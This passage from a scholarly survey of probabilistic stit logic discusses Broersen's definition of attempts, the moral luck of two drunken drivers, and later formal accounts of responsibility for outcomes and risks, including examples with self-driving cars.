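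Broersen makes this remark about the operator with bounds, but it applies equally to attempts, since choosing the option most likely to produce a result is also only evidence of aiming at it. Whether an action counts as an attempt depends heavily on which alternatives the model contains. His model of a drunken driver includes an option even more likely to end in a collision, so driving home does not count as an attempt to hit someone.

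The definition also excludes many real attempts. Suppose Ada nudges the door because she wants to open it without damaging it. She does not count as attempting to open it, since shoving gives a better chance. She even counts as attempting to keep it shut, because it stays shut with a chance of 0.7 if she nudges and 0.6 if she shoves. If she could also walk away, which leaves the door shut for certain, she no longer counts as attempting to keep it shut, but she still does not count as attempting to open it. Similarly, in the lottery example, someone who buys one ticket but could have bought two does not count as attempting to win.

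Broersen calls an attempt a kind of maximal expected utility. This description is exact for an agent that values φ at 1 and everything else at 0, because its expected utility then equals its chance of φ. Ada also cares about the state of the door, so her best choice overall is not her best choice for opening it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen later used expected utility in a logic of obligation, in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021).

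If the definition dropped its first condition, that the agent take the best choice, it would require only that some alternative has a lower chance of success. With walking away as a third choice, Ada's nudge would then count as an attempt to open the door. But it would also count as an attempt to keep the door shut, since shoving gives a lower chance of that. The first condition prevents this when the chances of the two results add up to one. A definition that included the agent's intention could also prevent it, by counting only the result Ada intends. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) provides operators that such a definition could use, since it combines stit with knowledge, belief, obligation and intention.

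However, not every attempt comes with an intention to succeed. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for attempting to solve a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he solves it. Belton has a reason to attempt the problem even if he does not intend to solve it. An intention to try would fit Belton better, but defining trying in terms of an intention to try would be circular.

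### When other agents' choices are correlated

When there are several other agents, the logic multiplies the probabilities of their choices. Suppose Ada wants to get into a house through a door or a window. Ben and Cleo are behind the door, which opens only if neither of them holds it. Ada thinks each has a 0.5 chance of holding the door, and that they will both do the same thing. So she believes the door has a 0.5 chance of opening, but the logic gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she gives the window a chance of 0.4, her best choice is the door, yet the logic classifies climbing through the window as the attempt to get in.

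Broersen appeals to the independence of choices to justify the multiplication, while noting that multiplying adds a new dimension to that idea. The justification fails because independence means only that every combination of choices is possible. Ben and Cleo can be free to act differently and still be very unlikely to do so.

Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, avoids the assumption by giving a weight to each possible world as a whole. To find the chance of φ given an agent's action, he takes the worlds compatible with that action and divides the weight of those where φ holds by the weight of them all. If the worlds in which Ben and Cleo act differently have very little weight, the chance that the door opens is close to 0.5. The chance that another agent makes a particular choice can also vary with the agent's own choice. But Streit treats the weights as objective probabilities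 shared by everyone, so his logic does not represent an agent who misjudges its chances.

*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) also attaches probabilities to whole courses of events, in its definition of ability. An agent can achieve a result with probability p if it has a strategy that ensures the result with that probability. Broersen can express a similar idea for a single step with ◇[ag xstit≥c]φ, which means that some available choice gives φ a chance of at least c.

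### Attempts as basic rather than defined

Other logics take attempts as primitive instead of defining them through chances. Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, treat attempts as directed at basic actions, such as raising an arm. Their central axiom is that an agent attempts an action if and only if it has the goal of attempting it. The attempt succeeds if the action's preconditions hold, and otherwise it fails. For raising an arm, the preconditions include that the arm is not paralysed or tied down. Even a failed attempt can have effects. Someone who points a gun and tries to pull the trigger may frighten the victim even if the trigger never moves.

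Lorini and colleagues' approach has an advantage when success is impossible. Suppose Ada pushes a door without knowing that it is locked and cannot open now. In Broersen's logic, the door is shut in every next state, so all her choices have a chance of 0 of opening it and none is an attempt to open it. The door was locked long before, so it would be inaccurate to say that nature chooses whether it is locked at the moment she pushes. For Lorini and colleagues, Ada's push is an attempt whose preconditions do not hold.

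Broersen distances his operator from this tradition, in which an attempt is a mental action that affects the environment only indirectly. He also contrasts it with the logic of the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken, which does not use subjective probabilities. Vanderveken regards attempts as the source of all other actions, including unintentional ones. He holds that trying to make an attempt is already making it, so an agent that tries always makes the attempt, even if it fails to reach its objective.

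Attempts are also basic in Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’* (2022). Each state lists which agents control which facts and which agents are attempting to change them. A fact changes in the next state if some agent both controls it and attempts to change it. An attempt without control fails, and by default the agent keeps trying until the fact changes. Agents can also control each other's attempts. In one example, an agent turns on the heating and makes another agent try to close the window, and the window closes one step later. The paper constructs histories and choices, which Broersen takes as given, from control and attempts. This gives the models a finite description, so a computer can check whether a formula is true in them.

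This logic has no probabilities, so whether an attempt succeeds depends only on the agent's control. It can represent Ada's push at the locked door as a failed attempt, but it cannot express that shoving a door gives her a better chance of success than nudging it.

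## Responsibility when the outcome depends on luck

Whether someone who attempts or risks harm actually causes it depends partly on what others do. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "moral luck" for the way factors beyond a person's control seem to affect how much blame the person deserves.

Broersen's 2014 chapter illustrates the problem with two drivers. Each drinks ten beers and drives home very carefully, knowing that he is taking a risk. After one kilometre, police stop one of them, measure a blood alcohol level of 0.15% and fine him 300 euros. The other hits and kills someone crossing the road after the same distance. His blood alcohol level is also 0.15%, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

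If the driver who kills a pedestrian is morally worse than the one who does not, the outcome must make the difference, because both men did the same thing up to that point. This conflicts with the plausible idea that people are morally responsible only for what they control, since neither man controlled whether a pedestrian crossed his path.

The conflict is often seen as a problem for Kantian ethics, which judges the action and not its result. Broersen argues that it affects consequentialists too. Suppose a consequentialist kills one person, correctly judging that this will probably save several others, but by bad luck nobody is saved. People are likely to judge the killer by the result, even though the choice was right under the killer's own theory.

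### Prohibiting a risk

As in his work on the legal grades of guilt, Broersen states moral rules with the violation constant, Viol. The logic does not spell out the moral code itself. It only says which choices lead to a violation:

- Prohibition on taking a risk of at least k of φ: □([ag xstit≥k]φ → [ag xstit≥1]Viol)
- Prohibition on attempting φ: □([ag xatt]φ → [ag xstit≥1]Viol)

An agent who makes a forbidden choice therefore guarantees a violation, whatever the other agents do. The corresponding obligations put a negation before the first operator, so an agent commits a violation by not giving φ a chance of at least k, or by not attempting φ.

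In Broersen's model, the driver believes that driving home carries a 0.4 chance of a police stop and a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. If the police also stop a driver who hits someone, he has a 0.6 chance of getting home without trouble and a 0.3 chance of being stopped without hitting anyone. He could avoid both dangers, perhaps by taking a taxi. He has a third option that makes a stop or a collision as likely as possible.

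Suppose morality forbids driving with at least a 0.1 chance of hitting someone. The driver's chance of hitting someone depends on his choice and beliefs, so it is 0.1 however the journey ends. He therefore violates the prohibition in all three outcomes, including the one in which he gets home undetected.

The prohibition on attempts does not apply to him, because the third option is more likely to end in a stop or a collision. Broersen calls him negligent, but in law a person who knows about the risk is reckless.

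The verdict also depends on k, and a lower k makes the prohibition stricter. If k is 0, every choice is a violation, and sober driving would be one too if k were very small. Broersen does not say how to set k.

A further difficulty is that the chances are the driver's own estimates. If the beer makes him so confident that he puts the risk at 0.05, he does not violate the prohibition. Broersen acknowledges that a legal theory of risk would need to consider objective probabilities and the risk a normal person would take, as well as the agent's own estimates, but he leaves this to future work.

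### A legal rule that depends on the outcome

In the legal version, taking the risk leads to a violation only if the bad result occurs. Broersen first writes the prohibition like this:

□([ag xstit≥k]φ → [ag xstit≥1](φ → Viol))

He then claims that it is equivalent to a simpler formula, which he adopts as his definition:

□([ag xstit≥1]φ → [ag xstit≥1]Viol)

The original formula implies the simplified one. Suppose an agent guarantees φ. Then its chance of φ is 1, which is at least k, so by the original formula it also guarantees "if φ, then Viol", meaning that φ is a violation if it occurs. The agent therefore guarantees Viol.

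The converse fails because the simplified formula applies only to agents who guarantee φ, and the driver does not guarantee that he hits someone. In a model where he takes the risk and hits a pedestrian, but the resulting state is not a violation, the original formula is false for k = 0.1, while the simplified formula can still be true. The formulas are equivalent only when k is 1.

The table compares what the three prohibitions require for a risk of at least 0.1 of hitting someone.

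| What happens | Chance | Moral prohibition | Original legal prohibition | Simplified legal prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He gets home | 0.6 | violation | no violation required | no violation required |
| Police stop him | 0.3 | violation | no violation required | no violation required |
| He hits someone | 0.1 | violation | violation | no violation required |

The 300-euro fine needs a separate rule about being stopped, and Broersen allows a different violation constant for each offence. But the simplified prohibition does not cover the manslaughter case it was meant to explain.

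The simplified legal obligation has the opposite fault. Under this definition, anyone who does not guarantee φ guarantees a violation, whatever the outcome. If φ is "nobody is hit", a sober driver with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone commits a violation even if they arrive safely.

Broersen concludes from the disappearance of k that a legal rule based strictly on outcomes has no subjective element, but k disappears only because of the mistaken simplification. Under the original formula, a driver who kills someone is liable only if he believed the risk was at least k. This is closer to a law against causing death recklessly, which requires both a state of mind and a result. Setting k to 0 in the original formula gives a rule based purely on outcomes, since every choice carries a risk of at least 0.

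Broersen does not simplify his legal prohibition on attempts, so the violation still depends on the result: □([ag xatt]φ → [ag xstit≥1](φ → Viol)). Oddly, a failed attempt at murder need not be a violation under this formula, although criminal law punishes attempted murder.

### Is outcome luck only legal?

Broersen concludes that luck in outcomes makes a legal difference but never a moral one. He suggests that people believe in moral luck because their legal views influence their moral views. He notes that Williams expected the term "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction.

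The moral prohibition counts every outcome of a forbidden choice as a violation, so it rules out moral luck by definition rather than by argument. Someone who believes in moral luck could adopt the formula Broersen calls legal as a moral rule, or use one moral violation for taking the risk and another for causing the death. The logic can express all of these views equally well.

Broersen therefore needs to explain why the law considers outcomes if morality does not. He gives two reasons, one of which is that courts cannot observe what a driver was thinking. Equal blood alcohol levels are evidence of equal risk-taking but do not prove it, so a worse outcome will always raise the suspicion that the driver who caused it took a greater risk.

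This suspicion can be reasonable. Suppose half of all drunken drivers are careful and have a 0.1 chance of killing someone, while the other half are wild and have a 0.5 chance. Then five out of six drivers who kill someone will be wild. But this justifies a harsher sentence only when the court does not know how the person drove. In Broersen's example, both men drove carefully, and many people would still judge them differently.

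His other reason is that the law regulates a whole society and sometimes sacrifices fairness to individuals. A 300-euro fine for killing someone after ten beers would send the wrong signal, and the public would demand a harsher punishment. Broersen accepts that this is partly "scapegoat justice".

This explanation fits poorly with Broersen's account of why people believe in moral luck. If the law gives the driver who kills a harsher punishment because the public demands it, the public already thinks the outcome matters. Broersen also says that laws cannot depart far from what people believe is morally justified. Moral opinion may therefore mainly shape the law, rather than the reverse.

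Legal liability also depends less on outcomes than Broersen's definitions suggest. The drunk driver stopped by the police pays a fine although he harmed nobody. His offence was driving drunk, and the stop only revealed it.

Even if Broersen is right about outcomes, there are other kinds of luck, such as luck in circumstances and in character, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel also described. A third man might have driven home drunk too if his car had not been at the garage. He commits no violation in Broersen's logic, because he never had the choice. Broersen finds such cases less interesting, though he appreciates Nagel's argument that denying luck in outcomes only moves the problem to character or intention.

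Broersen says he could arguably have found his explanation without the formal work, but he thinks the logic helped him reach it sooner and makes it more convincing. The logic makes the disagreement precise, since the moral and legal rules differ in whether Viol depends on φ.

### What an agent should do, given its beliefs

Someone who chose well can also have bad luck. In their 2021 logic of obligation, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss such a case from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for eight hours. The patient ate an hour before arriving at the hospital, but the chart wrongly shows a long enough fast, so the anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies.

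Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign a value of 1 to the patient being ready for surgery, 0 to withholding the drug and −1 to the patient's death. The anaesthetist thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the patient has fasted, so giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it. She ought to give the drug given her beliefs, although she ought to withhold it given the facts. They regard this as a good reason to excuse her.

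Unlike Broersen's earlier logic, the new logic also assigns probabilities to facts that are already fixed, such as whether the patient has eaten. It can therefore represent an agent who is mistaken about its situation.

Expected value also removes the need for a threshold k. Suppose getting home by car is worth 1, taking a taxi or being stopped is worth 0, and killing someone is worth −100. Driving then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.4, which is less than 0, so both drivers ought to have taken a taxi. The verdict is the same whatever happens on the road, but it depends on how bad a death is compared with the convenience of driving.

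The same logic includes an objective kind of obligation, from the philosopher John Horty, that does not use probabilities. It rules out an action only if another action is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in some cases. With the values above, driving is better than taking a taxi if the road is clear and worse if someone is crossing. Neither action is ruled out, so the drivers have no objective obligation to take a taxi.

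Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give ethics for AI as one motive for this work. They hope proof systems for such logics will help people test whether AI systems behave ethically.

### Responsibility for what happened

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, a doctoral thesis that Broersen supervised, combines action, knowledge, intention and obligation in one logic. It separates active responsibility, for bringing a result about, from passive responsibility, for failing to prevent it. In their simplest forms, with [α]φ for "α sees to it that φ", they are:

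- Active: [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ
- Passive: φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ

Active and passive responsibility both require that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. The driver who kills a pedestrian is not actively responsible for the death, since his choice did not guarantee it, but he is passively responsible because he could have taken a taxi. The stopped driver is not responsible for a death, because nobody died.

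Luck therefore affects what a person is responsible for, but not necessarily how bad the person's conduct was. Someone who denies moral luck can accept that one driver is responsible for a death and the other is not, and still hold that they deserve equal blame.

In the thesis, the degree of blame also depends on what the agent knows and intends. Ramírez Abarca describes a driver approaching a crossing full of schoolchildren. The driver is most to blame if they drive on knowingly and intentionally, and less to blame if a terrorist in the car is threatening their family. They are even less to blame if a hacker has swapped the pedals and they were trying to brake.

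Luck cannot change these mental components, because in the thesis an agent's intentions are the same on every history through the moment of choice. Each intention is a set of possible situations. The anaesthetist's only specific intention contains just the situation in which the patient has fasted and becomes ready for surgery, so she does not intend the death even though she causes it. A drunken driver who intends only to get home has that intention whether or not he hits someone.

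The thesis also proposes a formula for recklessness, but it does not fit the drunken driver. The formula requires that the agent's action guaranteed the illegal result, and driving drunk does not guarantee that anyone will die.

Streit uses probability to deal with results that an agent makes likely but does not guarantee. He compares two accounts of responsibility. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao hold an agent responsible for a result if it could have prevented that result whatever others did. Marek Sergot requires only that the agent could have prevented it given what the others actually did.

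Sergot's example favours his own account. Alice carries a vase outside, Bob leaves it alone, and rain ruins it. Alice seems responsible, but she could not have guaranteed the vase's safety, since Bob might have carried it out instead. Given that Bob left it alone, she could have kept it safe.

Streit replies with a case that neither account handles. Alice and Bob each choose to load a gun with a real bullet instead of a blank, and both shoot the same person. Two bullets are certain to kill, while one may or may not. Neither could have guaranteed the person's survival, even given what the other did, yet both seem at least partly responsible for the death.

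He proposes that an agent is responsible for a result that occurred if the agent could have taken another action that would have made the result less likely. The principle has two versions, one that holds the actions of others fixed and one that does not. The accounts of Naumov and Tao and of Sergot are the special cases in which the other action reduces the chance of the result to 0. Streit concludes that neither version is correct in general. The first suits an agent who knows what the others will do, and the second suits an agent who does not.

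According to Streit, Alice is responsible for the vase in both versions, whatever positive weights the possible worlds have. This is not quite right for the version that leaves Bob's action open. If the weights make Bob very likely to carry the vase into the rain whenever Alice leaves it inside, leaving it there could make its ruin more likely. Streit's claim does hold if her choice doesn't influence Bob or the weather.

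An agent can raise the chance of a result without causing it. Suppose both drunken drivers are on the same road and one of them kills a pedestrian. The other also made that death more likely, so under Streit's definition he is responsible for it too. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, distinguish responsibility based on what an agent could have done from responsibility based on actual causes. They look for the smallest sets of moves that were enough to produce the result, which would leave out the driver who hit nobody. However, the agents' moves fully determine what happens in their models, so the models do not represent risk.

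### Responsibility for the risk itself

Some recent work measures responsibility by probabilities instead of results. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. If they brake, one has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the other a 0.6 chance.

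If neither car brakes, the crash is certain, whereas its chance would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked. Mu and Najib divide the difference of 0.88 between the cars using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each participant adds to a result. The car with the better chance of stopping gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24, because the first car's failure to brake did more to raise the chance of a crash.

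This measure depends on the agents' strategies, not on how events turn out. If a drunken driver is the only agent and the pedestrian's movements count as chance, his degree of responsibility is 0.1, the difference between driving and taking a taxi. That degree is the same whether he kills the pedestrian or the police stop him.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, explicitly reject the requirement that the harm occur. They point to offences such as reckless driving and leaving a gun where a child can reach it, which show that the law can also penalise a risk even if no harm results.

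Gladyshev and colleagues give an example in which a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. A health adviser can prescribe treatments that reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so if responsibility requires that the adviser could have prevented the death, the adviser is not responsible. Gladyshev and colleagues hold that an adviser who prescribes either of the two more dangerous treatments is to blame even if the patient survives.

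On this account, agents do not always have to choose the safest option. A self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, a 0.005% risk if it speeds up and no risk if it stops in a car park. Blaming it for keeping its speed would be too strict, so the account adds another kind of responsibility, for increasing the existing risk. The car is responsible in this sense if it speeds up, but not if it keeps its speed.

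Both drunken drivers could have chosen a safer option, so on the stricter standard both are responsible for the risk they took. But on that standard, a sober driver who could have stayed at home is also responsible for the risk he took. Broersen's threshold k can separate the sober driver from the drunken ones if there is a principled way to choose k.
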